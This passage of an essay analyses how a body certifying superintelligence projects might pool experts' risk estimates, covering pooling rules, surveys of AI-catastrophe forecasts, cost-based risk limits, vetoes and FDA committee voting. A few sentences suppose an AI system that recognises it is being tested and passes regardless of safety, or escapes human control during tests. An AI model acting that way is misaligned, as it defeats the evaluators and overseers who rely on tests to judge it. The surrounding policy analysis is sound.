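People who want a certifying body to listen to lone dissenters often mention Frances Kelsey. In 1960, soon after she joined the FDA, a company applied for US approval of thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and refused to approve the drug, despite repeated pressure from the company. She asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy before doctors linked it to birth defects in late 1961. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them in the United States.

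Peter Duesberg is the opposite example. He was an eminent molecular biologist at Berkeley who had done pioneering work on cancer genes. In 1987 he began to argue that HIV was harmless and did not cause AIDS, which he later blamed on drug use and on AZT, an early AIDS medicine. Other scientists tested his claims by comparing British haemophiliacs who had caught HIV from contaminated clotting treatments with those who had not. By the early 1990s, patients with severe haemophilia and HIV were dying at about ten times the rate of those with severe haemophilia alone. Duesberg still kept to his view and joined the advisory panel set up by Mbeki, the South African president who turned to AIDS dissenters.

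An official could not have used credentials or courage to decide which of the two to believe. Duesberg was the more distinguished scientist, and both resisted pressure. But Kelsey wanted the company to supply evidence it didn't have, while Duesberg wanted doctors to set aside a large body of evidence they already had. Kelsey was also less alone than in the popular story, since colleagues who reviewed the application with her shared her doubts and the agency let her decision stand.

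The body can't learn from such stories how often lone dissenters are right. People remember Kelsey because she prevented a disaster and Duesberg because his ideas contributed to one. Hardly anyone remembers the many dissenting experts who were wrong and did no harm. Suppose ten lone dissenters are remembered for being right. If 100 people dissented in similar circumstances, the success rate is 10%, and using that as the chance that A is right gives a total risk of about 3.1%. If 10,000 dissented, the rate is 0.1% and the total risk is 0.13%. The body would refuse the project in the first case and could certify it in the second, although it had heard the same ten stories.

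It is also unclear which critics to count. The rate would probably be higher for qualified critics with a specific, checkable argument than for all critics of an official decision, since the larger group includes people with no relevant knowledge. The certifying body could begin its own count by recording the outcome of every significant objection, including those that failed. But some objections would never have a known outcome. Kelsey's refusal looks wise today because other countries sold the drug and discovered the harm it did. If every country refused a superintelligence project on A's advice, nobody would find out whether A had been right.

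## Combining experts' probabilities of catastrophe

Besides A's argument, the certifying body has twenty probabilities. To compare them with whatever limit governments set on the risk, it may want to combine them into one number with a formula called a pooling rule. For the example panel, three common rules give answers ranging from 0.1% to 6.3%, so the choice of rule could change the verdict.

### Three rules and three answers

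The linear pool is the ordinary average of the probabilities:

linear pool = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The logarithmic pool averages odds instead. If an event has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), so 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999. The body multiplies the experts' odds together, takes the nth root (which gives the geometric mean) and turns the result back into a probability:

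pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

The body could also simply take the median.

| Pooling rule | All twenty experts | Without B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 6.3% | 1.7% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.18% | 0.11% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The body should believe the average if it thinks that exactly one of the twenty experts has the right probability and it has no idea which. B then has a one in twenty chance of being right, so B's 95% contributes 4.75 of the 6.3 percentage points. A contributes another 1.5, and the other eighteen together contribute less than 0.1.

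The logarithmic pool depends on ratios, so very low figures matter as much as very high ones. C's estimate is a hundredth of the majority's and cancels about three-quarters of the effect of A's estimate. In the linear pool, C's estimate lowers the result by only 0.005 percentage points. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* interprets the logarithmic pool as an average of the experts' evidence, because the logarithm of the odds is a natural measure of how strongly evidence favours one answer.

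### Vetoes and exaggeration

In the logarithmic pool, a single answer of 0% makes the product of the odds zero, so the pooled risk is 0% even if the other nineteen experts all said 95%. A single answer of 100% likewise forces the result to 100%, and if one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the formula is undefined. Experts could easily give such answers, because some do claim certainty. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* describes a survey in which AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment went as high as 100%.

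The body could forbid answers of 0% and 100%, but experts could still exaggerate. If C said one in ten billion instead of one in 100,000, the logarithmic pool would fall from 0.18% to 0.10%. Both answers mean C sees practically no danger, and nobody could show which was more accurate.

Only pessimists can sway the linear pool much by exaggerating, and a single pessimist has something close to a veto. Suppose the limit is 0.2% and nineteen experts put the risk at 0.1%. If the twentieth said anything above 2.1%, the average would exceed the limit, and no optimist could lower it much, even by answering 0%.

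The median avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on how extreme an answer is, but that also makes it slow to respond to a good argument. If A persuaded seven of the seventeen, nine of the twenty experts would put the risk at 30% or more, and the median would still be 0.1%. Persuading an eighth would raise it to about 15%.

### What each rule preserves

A pooling rule should arguably give the same answer whether the experts learn something before or after the body combines their opinions. Suppose the developer runs a new test, and all twenty experts agree that the result is ten times as likely if the project will end in catastrophe as if it won't. Each expert should then multiply their odds of catastrophe by ten. With the logarithmic pool, the answer is about 1.7% whether the experts update before pooling or the body pools first and then multiplies the pooled odds by ten.

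With the linear pool, the same experts and evidence can produce a figure about four times as high if the body pools the probabilities before updating them rather than after. If the body pools first, the probability rises from 6.3% to 40%. If the experts update first, the seventeen move from 0.1% to about 1%, A moves from 30% to 81% and B from 95% to 99.5%, and the average is only 9.9%.

The logarithmic pool has this advantage only when the experts agree on what the evidence shows. A and the seventeen disagree about the developer's tests, because A thinks a system that recognised it was being tested would have passed whether or not it was safe.

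The linear pool is better when a catastrophe can happen in more than one way. Suppose two experts each put the total risk at 10%. One gives 9.9% to the developer losing control of the system and 0.1% to criminals stealing it, and the other reverses these figures. The linear pool averages them, giving 5% for each route and 10% in total. If the body applies the logarithmic pool only to the totals, it also gets 10%. But if it pools the three outcomes (loss of control, theft and no catastrophe) and then adds up the two bad ones, it gets about 2.2%, although both experts think the risk is 10%.

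Statisticians call this advantage of the linear pool the marginalisation property. It matters because a developer could lower the logarithmic result by persuading the body to list many separate routes. The body should decide on the list of outcomes before anyone gives a probability.

No sensible rule has both advantages. Genest showed that the only rule meeting two appealing requirements of this kind is to adopt one expert's probabilities and ignore everyone else's, which would defeat the purpose of having a panel. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the many pooling methods that statisticians had proposed by then.

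Dietrich and List conclude in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that linear pooling may be justified on procedural grounds, as a fair way to give each member an equal say, but not on epistemic grounds, as a good way to find the truth. They think that geometric pooling (another name for the logarithmic pool) and multiplicative pooling can both be justified on epistemic grounds. Which of the two is appropriate depends on the information behind the experts' opinions.

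### Extremizing

Multiplicative pooling suits experts who have each found different evidence. Suppose two experts initially put a project's risk of catastrophe at 1%. One finds a flaw in the monitoring software, the other finds an unrelated flaw in the physical controls, and each raises their estimate to 10%. The average, the logarithmic pool and the median are all 10%. But each expert's discovery multiplied the odds of catastrophe by 11, so someone who knew about both flaws would multiply the original odds by 121 and put the risk at 55%, as multiplicative pooling does.

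Forecasters often use a cruder correction called extremizing. They pool the opinions and then push the result further from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. The idea is that each forecaster is cautious because they have only part of the evidence, while the group has more of it and should be more confident. Extremizing has often improved group forecasts of political events.

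Squaring the example panel's pooled odds would be dangerous for a certifying body. It would lower the logarithmic result from 0.18% to about one in 320,000. The seventeen experts have read the same test results, and squaring the odds would count those results again. The lower figure might be reasonable if each expert had found a separate reason to think the project safe. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* warns that the combined answer is quite sensitive to whether experts' information overlaps.

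*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives an extreme example of overlap. It asked 241 language models from 33 developers a survey question about extinction or similar disempowerment. The models were trained on much of the same text, including discussions of surveys of human experts, so their answers are far from independent, and extremizing them would only add false confidence.

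Extremizing can also move the estimate in the wrong direction. The two experts who each found a flaw both said 10%, which is below 50%, so squaring the odds would lower the estimate to 1.2% when it should rise to 55%. The method assumes that people start at 50% before they see any evidence. For a rare disaster, the starting point is usually much lower, so an estimate of 10% may already be a warning. The body would do better to have members share their evidence before giving estimates, which is also how it would uncover a hidden profile.

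### Cooke's test questions

All these rules weight the experts equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that gives more weight to those who have proved accurate. Before the main question, each expert answers test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

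Cooke's method then gives each expert two scores. The first measures calibration, or how well their stated confidence matches their results. With ten questions, about nine of the true values should fall inside the expert's ranges, so an expert whose ranges contained only four would score very badly. The second measures how informative the ranges are, since anyone could include every true value by making the ranges uselessly wide. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration is too poor. The organisers then take a weighted average of the experts' answers to the main question.

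The method is appealing for a body that can't judge the experts' arguments, but elaborate weights may not be worth the trouble. *Combining forecasts* (1989), a review of the research, found that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones.

A larger problem is finding suitable test questions, since no expert has a record of judging superintelligence projects. Superforecasters, people who did unusually well in forecasting competitions, come closest to having a proven record. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they earned that title mainly by answering geopolitical questions. They may be good at judging how likely a government is to fall within a year, but this doesn't show that they can judge whether a new kind of machine would escape human control.

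Testing experts on nearer-term questions, such as the result of the experiment on secretly trained models, would at least identify those who are overconfident about AI in general. But C might predict ordinary progress very well for years and still miss the one occasion when a system behaves in a new way. The choice of questions could also change the average substantially. If B did badly on them and received no weight, the average would fall from 6.3% to 1.7% because of B's errors about something other than the risk of catastrophe.

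### How far apart real forecasts are

Researchers have collected probabilities of AI catastrophe from several groups. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for superforecasters and specialists in various threats to humanity, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that about 170 people, half from each group, debated 59 questions. They first made their own forecasts, then discussed them within their own group, and finally joined mixed groups and forecast again.

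The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes the results as reported in The Economist. The median AI expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by the end of the century was nearly six times the median superforecaster's, and for extinction it was nearly eight times.

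The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about AI catastrophe again in May and June 2026, as part of a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses the same 10% definition but asks for separate estimates depending on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow case, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid case, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, which is much closer to what a certifying body would be asked to approve.

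AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed a wider set of AI researchers since 2016. It asks them for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results for 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

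| Forecasters | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 10% |
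| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |

Superforecasters are sometimes more worried than experts. In 2026, FRI asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 70% for superforecasters, 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The superforecasters' low estimates in 2022 may therefore reflect doubts about whether an AI disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, rather than a belief that AI is harmless. FRI reports that forecasters in the latest survey disagreed about whether a disaster would grow that large, with some expecting early accidents to prompt protective laws in time.

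Experts' probabilities depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if nothing changed. These results look far more alarming than FRI's partly because the threshold was much lower. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for example, counted as catastrophic, whereas FRI's threshold of a tenth of humanity would mean about 800 million deaths.

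Experts can give different answers to questions that seem to ask the same thing but are worded differently. Portfolio reports that the researchers AI Impacts surveyed expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but gave 2098 for when every occupation could be automated. Answers to the risk question varied less with wording. All three versions had a median of 5% or 10% in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

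The estimate also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to people attending a talk at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. People who come to a talk on extinction are probably more worried than most. The AI Impacts survey has a similar weakness, though nobody knows which way it skews the results. Only 10% of those invited in 2024 replied, and AI Impacts thinks the survey probably included too few researchers from the leading companies.

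### The number that nobody holds

Even with a perfect survey, a certifying body would have to decide how to combine differing estimates. In AI Impacts' latest results, the median was 10% but the mean was 18.3%, so a body using the mean would report nearly twice the risk of one using the median. Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. He argues that the public can usually trust an expert consensus, but that these figures show a field that can't agree on anything and offer non-experts little guidance.

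I think he is too pessimistic about their use. If governments would accept a risk of 0.2%, then 1%, 10% and 25% are all far too high, and an official would not need to know which was right. The disagreement matters only when some estimates are above the limit and others are below it. However, these researchers were estimating the risk from AI in general, not from one project with its own safety case, so the certifying body can't use their answers to decide a particular application.

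The example panel's estimates do fall on both sides of the limit, which makes a single figure misleading. The average of 6.3% makes the panel look moderately worried, though nobody on it holds that view. Seventeen think the risk is about a sixtieth of that, and A thinks it is nearly five times as high. If all twenty had said 6.3%, the average would be the same, but no one would be proposing to certify the project. The body might also have less to investigate. An experiment that settled A's argument could change the outcome, and a panel that agreed on 6.3% might not have a comparable question to settle.

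In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while sceptics put it at 0.12%. Averaging these gives about 10% and logarithmic pooling gives 1.7%, but either figure would misrepresent both groups.

Instead of combining the numbers, a group can express its opinion as a range or a set of probabilities. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the subject, covers these "imprecise probabilities". The example panel's range would run from 0.001% to 95%. That shows the disagreement, but it is too wide to base a decision on, and it would be the same if half the panel agreed with B.

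Publishing every expert's estimate, anonymously if necessary, and the result under each rule would be more informative. Readers could see that seventeen of the twenty answers are identical and that, with a limit of 0.2%, the linear pool would lead to refusal and the other two rules to certification, whether or not B is on the panel. With a limit of 0.15%, the logarithmic pool would lead to refusal if B is on the panel and certification otherwise.

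A developer needs a yes or a no, and three results from three different rules for combining the experts' estimates don't provide one. Someone still has to set a limit and choose which result to compare with it. If the body made that choice after seeing the estimates, it could pick the rule that gave the verdict it wanted. The law that set up the body should therefore name the rule in advance and require the body to publish the results from the other rules as well.

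The choice of rule hardly matters unless the rules lead to different verdicts. If they do, the body can remove the outlying experts one at a time to find out whose opinion is responsible. The example panel's average stays well above 0.2% without B, but falls to 0.09% when A is removed too. The body should therefore spend its remaining time on A's argument, because no formula can determine whether A is right.

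## Whether pessimists and optimists should count equally

The ordinary average gives A and B the same weight as C and each of the seventeen. People who object to this usually have one of two reasons, which are easy to confuse. Some think that certifying an unsafe system may do far more harm than refusing a safe one. Others think that some people's opinions are better evidence about a project than others' are. "Better safe than sorry" supports only the first reason, since a warning isn't more likely to be true just because ignoring it would be disastrous.

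### A limit based on the costs

Suppose that going ahead brings a benefit if the project is safe and a loss if it isn't, while refusing brings neither. On average, going ahead is worthwhile if:

(1 − risk) × benefit > risk × loss

Rearranging this gives the highest risk the certifying body should accept:

risk < benefit / (benefit + loss)

| Size of the loss | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Equal to the benefit | 50% |
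| 19 times the benefit | 5% |
| 99 times the benefit | 1% |
| 500 times the benefit | 0.2% |
| 9,999 times the benefit | 0.01% |

A government that sets the limit at 0.2% is therefore treating a catastrophe as about 500 times as bad as success would be good. The example panel meets that limit under the logarithmic pool (0.18%) but exceeds it under the linear pool (6.3%). It would pass under the linear pool only if the government treated a catastrophe as less than about 15 times as bad as success would be good.

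Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid judging how bad such a mistake would be. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. People should want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

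Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept any hypothesis. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it, and the formula above assumes this division of work. But Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that the consequences of error matter before there is any probability to report. Three groups of pathologists had examined the same slides of liver from rats fed dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling a borderline slide cancerous raises the chance of a false alarm, while calling it healthy raises the chance of missing a danger. An AI tester who has to record a model's odd answer as either deception or a glitch faces the same choice.

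If the limit already reflects how bad each kind of error would be, giving pessimists' probabilities extra weight counts the harm of false certification twice. Suppose the body gives A and B double weight in the logarithmic pool because false certification is the worse error. The pooled risk rises from 0.18% to 0.34%, and the body refuses the project. Doubling their weights has the same effect as treating a catastrophe as nearly 1,000 times as bad as success is good, although ministers had settled on 500.

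Heather Douglas's point means that experts can also count the consequences of error twice without anyone noticing. An expert who multiplies three uncertain quantities, and doubles each to be safe, reports eight times their best estimate. Giddings and Mangano had good reason to assume the worst about black holes, because they wanted to show that even then there was no danger. But a number that the body will compare with a limit should be the expert's best estimate. The body should also ask which judgment calls went into the estimate and how much it would change if each had gone the other way.

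### What delay costs

Optimists can use the same formula to argue for a much higher limit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped bring the dangers of superintelligence to wide attention, compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that a superintelligence could cure ageing and raise that to about 1,400 years. The benefit is then 1,360 years and the loss is 40, so the highest acceptable risk is 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would still be 33%.

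These limits are far above 0.2% mainly because Bostrom counts only people alive today. Extinction would take 40 years from each of them, but it would also prevent all later generations from existing, and anyone who counts those generations will think the loss vastly larger. Bostrom chose this restriction deliberately, and in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong he says he would not argue that it is the correct view. The 97% limit also assumes that 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

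Governments can also wait, so Bostrom adds a model of timing in which safety work steadily reduces the risk while people go on dying. His equations imply that the best moment to launch is when the risk falls to:

(death rate now − death rate afterwards) / (death rate now + rate at which safety work reduces the risk)

The table below shows the result if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

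| Yearly cost of waiting | Launch when the risk falls to |
|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die (Bostrom's assumption) | 19% |
| 0.75% of people die (170,000 a day) | 6% |
| 0.1% chance that something else destroys humanity | 0.9% |

Under Bostrom's assumption, a project that starts at a risk of 50% should wait about nine years. By then, another year of waiting would improve the chance of a safe launch by about 2%, while slightly more than 2% of people would die during that year. But his death rate is too high for the near future. He gets 2.5% a year by spreading deaths evenly over a life expectancy of 40 years, whereas 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year.

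The last row is for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, and its 0.1% is invented. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also weighs AI risk against other threats to humanity, and Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. In the formula above, a limit of 0.2% makes sense only if those other threats add up to about 0.02% a year, or if safety work is much faster.

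Some critics reject Bostrom's conclusion outright. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls it accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's reasoning implies that Haggstrom, who is 58, should be in more of a hurry than most people, but Haggstrom worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

Bostrom favours developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because he expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the real system to study. The 2025 statement calls for consensus before anyone builds the system. If Bostrom is right, a year of waiting before the system is built improves safety less than a year of waiting just afterwards, although the earlier wait also avoids the danger of a system escaping during tests.

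### Less careful rivals and permanent refusals

Refusing a project may also be risky, because a less careful rival might then build a superintelligence. Suppose a refusal has a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe this way, and going ahead would remove that risk. If the loss is 500 times the benefit, the highest acceptable risk rises from 0.2% to about 1.2%. The example panel's estimate would then be well below the limit under the logarithmic pool, but still above it under the linear one.

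The calculation assumes that the approved project would stop the rival. If the rival would continue anyway, approving the first project only adds a second danger. Every developer can claim that its competitors are worse, so the body should ask for evidence of who those competitors are and how far behind.

Bostrom also warns that a pause meant to be short could become a permanent ban. The people in charge of a launch will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and so may their successors. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but he worries more about an international body with broad discretion over timing, which is what a certifying body would be.

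The body's founding law could require it to reconsider each refusal after a fixed period, with fresh evidence and some new members. A refusal shouldn't automatically become permission when the period ends, because that would reward a developer for waiting without fixing anything.

### What irreversibility adds

Pessimists can answer that governments can reverse a refusal, but extinction is permanent. The basic formula leaves this out because it treats the choice as now or never.

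Suppose the risk is 0.18%, as the logarithmic pool estimates, and the loss would be 500 times the benefit. Going ahead now has an average value of about a tenth of the benefit. Suppose also that waiting a year would reduce the benefit by 5% but allow a test that catches half of all unsafe projects and passes every safe one. Waiting would then have an average value of about half the original benefit, so the body should wait even though the project already meets the limit.

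This justifies only a delay that produces information. If no test or research result were due within the year, waiting would lose 5% of the benefit and gain nothing.

Refusal is also irreversible for the roughly 62 million people who die in a typical year, some of whom an earlier launch might have saved. But the survivors of a mistaken refusal can still change the policy, which would be impossible after extinction.

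### What a predictable dissenter reveals

The second reason for unequal treatment is that some answers are more informative than others. B rejects nearly every project, so the body learns little when B rejects this one. Suppose B rejects 99.9% of unsafe systems and 98% of safe ones. B's rejection is then only 1.02 times as likely for an unsafe system as for a safe one. But B approves 2% of safe systems and 0.1% of unsafe ones, so B's approval would be 20 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one.

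If the body put the risk at 1% before hearing from B, B's dissent would raise it to 1.02%, while B's approval would cut it to 0.05%. Yet B's 95% estimate accounts for most of the linear pool's 6.3%. B may be right that all such systems are dangerous, but that claim belongs in the body's starting estimate for every project. Counting it again each time B votes would treat one general argument as new evidence about each design.

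C may be equally predictable. If C approves 99.9% of safe systems and 98% of unsafe ones, C's approval hardly matters, but C's refusal would be 20 times as likely for an unsafe system as for a safe one, and would raise the risk from 1% to about 17%. A's dissent would matter more than B's if A sometimes says yes. If A rejected 60% of unsafe systems and 6% of safe ones, A's dissent would be 10 times as likely for an unsafe system. A majority member who would certify anything deserves as little weight as B.

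The political scientist Randall Calvert worked out the general result in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985). As Myers explains it in *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998), an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. Calvert also found that under some conditions rational decision makers should consult people who share their own leaning. The example shows why. If the body puts the risk at 0.1% and is about to certify, B's dissent would leave the estimate almost unchanged, but C's refusal would raise it to about 2%, so only C could change the body's mind.

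The developer's own engineers often know a project best, but they also have a strong reason to favour it. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do better to drop the aligned one, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader should drop the informed adviser instead. Adding a second adviser can therefore make the first less honest, so the body shouldn't assume that more advisers are always better.

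The body can use this only if it knows how each expert leans. It could give the panel invented safety cases, some with planted flaws, and record who approves which. Its estimates would be rough, since B would approve only about one sound case in fifty. Experts might also judge real cases differently from test cases, especially if they wanted to look more open-minded than they were.

The greater danger is that a developer bribes or threatens a pessimist into approving the project. Suppose the chance that this happened to B is 1%, whether or not the project is safe. B's approval would then favour safety by less than 3 to 1, rather than 20 to 1. The more weight the body gives to a pessimist's change of mind, the more a developer gains by arranging one. The body should therefore ask what new evidence changed B's mind and have someone else check it.

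### The unilateralist's curse and the lone veto

Some people would give pessimists a veto because false certification could do so much harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain the problem with letting any one party decide alone. They imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the most optimistic goes ahead and changes the climate for everyone. All twenty may mean well, but the outcome depends on the country that most overestimates the value of acting.

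Certifying bodies could have this problem if five countries each had one and a licence from any of them was enough. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each decision maker estimates a project's value with a random error, typically of about 1 unit. If the true value is −1, each body has a 16% chance of wrongly approving the project, and there is a 58% chance that at least one of the five will.

A veto causes the same problem in reverse, since the most pessimistic person decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues cite the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, any of which can block a resolution. The table applies their model to a panel of twenty judging a worthwhile project with a true value of +1.

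| Objectors needed to block the project | Chance that the panel blocks it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | Less than 0.1% |

A bad project with a true value of −1 would almost certainly fail under all three rules, so in this model the lone veto adds hardly any safety. But the model assumes people's errors are independent. If the seventeen share a mistake, ten objectors may never come forward, and A's objection may be the only warning the body gets. The body would still have to answer A's argument even if A couldn't block the project alone.

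Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people with a veto should allow for the curse. Before using it, they should imagine that everyone else favours the project, since the veto changes the result only in that case, and ask whether the project still looks bad. In one version of the model, members of a group of four should veto a project only if they estimate its value at below −1, rather than below zero. Alternatively, Bostrom and colleagues suggest, members could "comply in action, defy in thought" by keeping their own estimate but letting the group decide, for instance by majority vote.

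Bostrom and colleagues admit that history seems to count against this advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this admission and argues that acting alone has usually done good. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that they needed more defiance. Ellsberg also gave the public information and left the decision to others. A panel member who publishes an objection does something similar, whereas one who vetoes a project takes the decision away from everyone else.

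Bostrom and colleagues also point out that the choice of voters can skew a majority vote. People who thought a technology was a bad idea may never have learned to build it. A panel of people who have trained large models could therefore lean towards optimism even if every member had an equal vote.

### Why unanimity can backfire

Requiring all twenty members to approve a project can produce many errors in both directions, even though giving everyone a veto looks like the most cautious rule. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed this for juries, and the reasoning also applies to a panel that must be unanimous to certify.

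In the earlier herding example, a project is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each member's private finding is right two times in three. A member who finds danger knows that their vote matters only if the other nineteen approve. If all nineteen are voting on their own findings, their approval is overwhelming evidence of safety, so the member should approve too. But the others can reason in the same way, which makes their approval much weaker evidence. In the stable outcome, members who find danger sometimes approve anyway.

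If members think the two errors equally bad, those who find danger still approve about 90% of the time. The panel then certifies 24% of unsafe projects and only 49% of safe ones. In the same example, a secret majority vote is wrong only about 4% of the time. If members thought false certification 500 times as bad as false rejection, the panel would certify almost no unsafe projects, but only about one in 200 safe ones.

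Real people may not calculate like this. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six. Under the unanimity rule, many people voted to convict when their own information pointed to innocence, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But contrary to their theory, the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. The theory therefore gives us more reason to think that a unanimity rule can make people hide their doubts than to think that it makes false certification more common.

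Unanimity is also less reassuring if someone may have captured the panel. *When consensus acquits* discusses the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, which by tradition acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict. The essay defends the rule by arguing that an honest panel and a captured one are hardest to tell apart when the vote is unanimous.

In the example panel, B's habits make honest unanimity very unlikely. Suppose an honest panel would approve a project unanimously one time in 1,000, and a captured panel always would. If the chance of capture was 1% before the vote, a result of twenty to nil would make capture ten times as likely as honest agreement. The body should then investigate the panel before it issues the certificate.

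## How FDA advisory committees vote and give reasons

The FDA has sought advice from committees of outside experts since the 1970s, and it often has to act when they disagree. The experts vote in public and give their reasons, but the agency makes the decision. A certifying body could likewise have its panel vote in public and give reasons, and leave the decision to its officials.

### From the briefing to the vote

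The FDA decides many applications alone but consults a committee when the evidence is unclear or the drug is controversial. A committee typically has eleven members who serve for four years. One represents consumers, and another represents the drug industry and can't vote. Guests who know the disease may join them, so between 6 and 18 people usually vote (Urfalino and Costa, 2010, *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*).

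The FDA and the company both prepare briefings on the evidence. The public typically gets these only about two working days before the meeting. The consumer group Public Citizen asked for five to seven in its *Comments at the FDA's Public Meeting*.

An advisory committee meeting usually lasts a day. The company and the FDA present their analyses, committee members question them, and registered members of the public can speak. The committee then discusses a few written questions, such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Members vote by pressing buttons at the same time. After the chair announces the totals, each member says on the record how they voted and why. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. It publishes the full transcript, which is often 300 to 500 pages long.

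Urfalino and Costa studied 38 FDA advisory committee votes from 2005 to mid-2007, when members still voted aloud. Many members gave no reason, and those who did usually mentioned a single point without explaining why it mattered more than the others. A certifying body might learn more by asking each member which objection came closest to changing their vote, and why it didn't.

The FDA rejects secret ballots because it wants to know which expert holds which opinion. Urfalino and Costa use a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham to show when secrecy would help. A doctor who hopes a company will hire them for its next trial can vote more freely if the company never learns how they voted. But a doctor who owns shares in the company gains from an approval even if the ballot is secret, and an open vote at least lets the public see a possible bias. Secrecy also fails when the vote is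 unanimous, because the tally reveals how everyone voted.

An AI panel would probably include people in both positions. If employers had bought out members' shares, the main remaining pressure would be the fear of losing future work, and the case for hiding names would be stronger. The body could then publish every vote and the reasons for it without naming the members.

### How the question affects the count

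In the example panel, asking about the conditions as well as the project loses only one vote, C's. But if the body asked whether the project should go ahead without conditions, only C would vote yes.

In February 2005 the FDA asked a committee whether the benefits and risks of Vioxx supported selling it in the United States. Vioxx's maker had withdrawn the painkiller the year before because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The committee voted 17 to 15 in favour. But Urfalino and Costa point out that four of the 17 were answering a different question. One wanted a lower dose, one wanted to allow the drug only for children, and two wanted restrictions they didn't specify. If those four had voted no to the FDA's question, the vote would have been 19 to 13 against.

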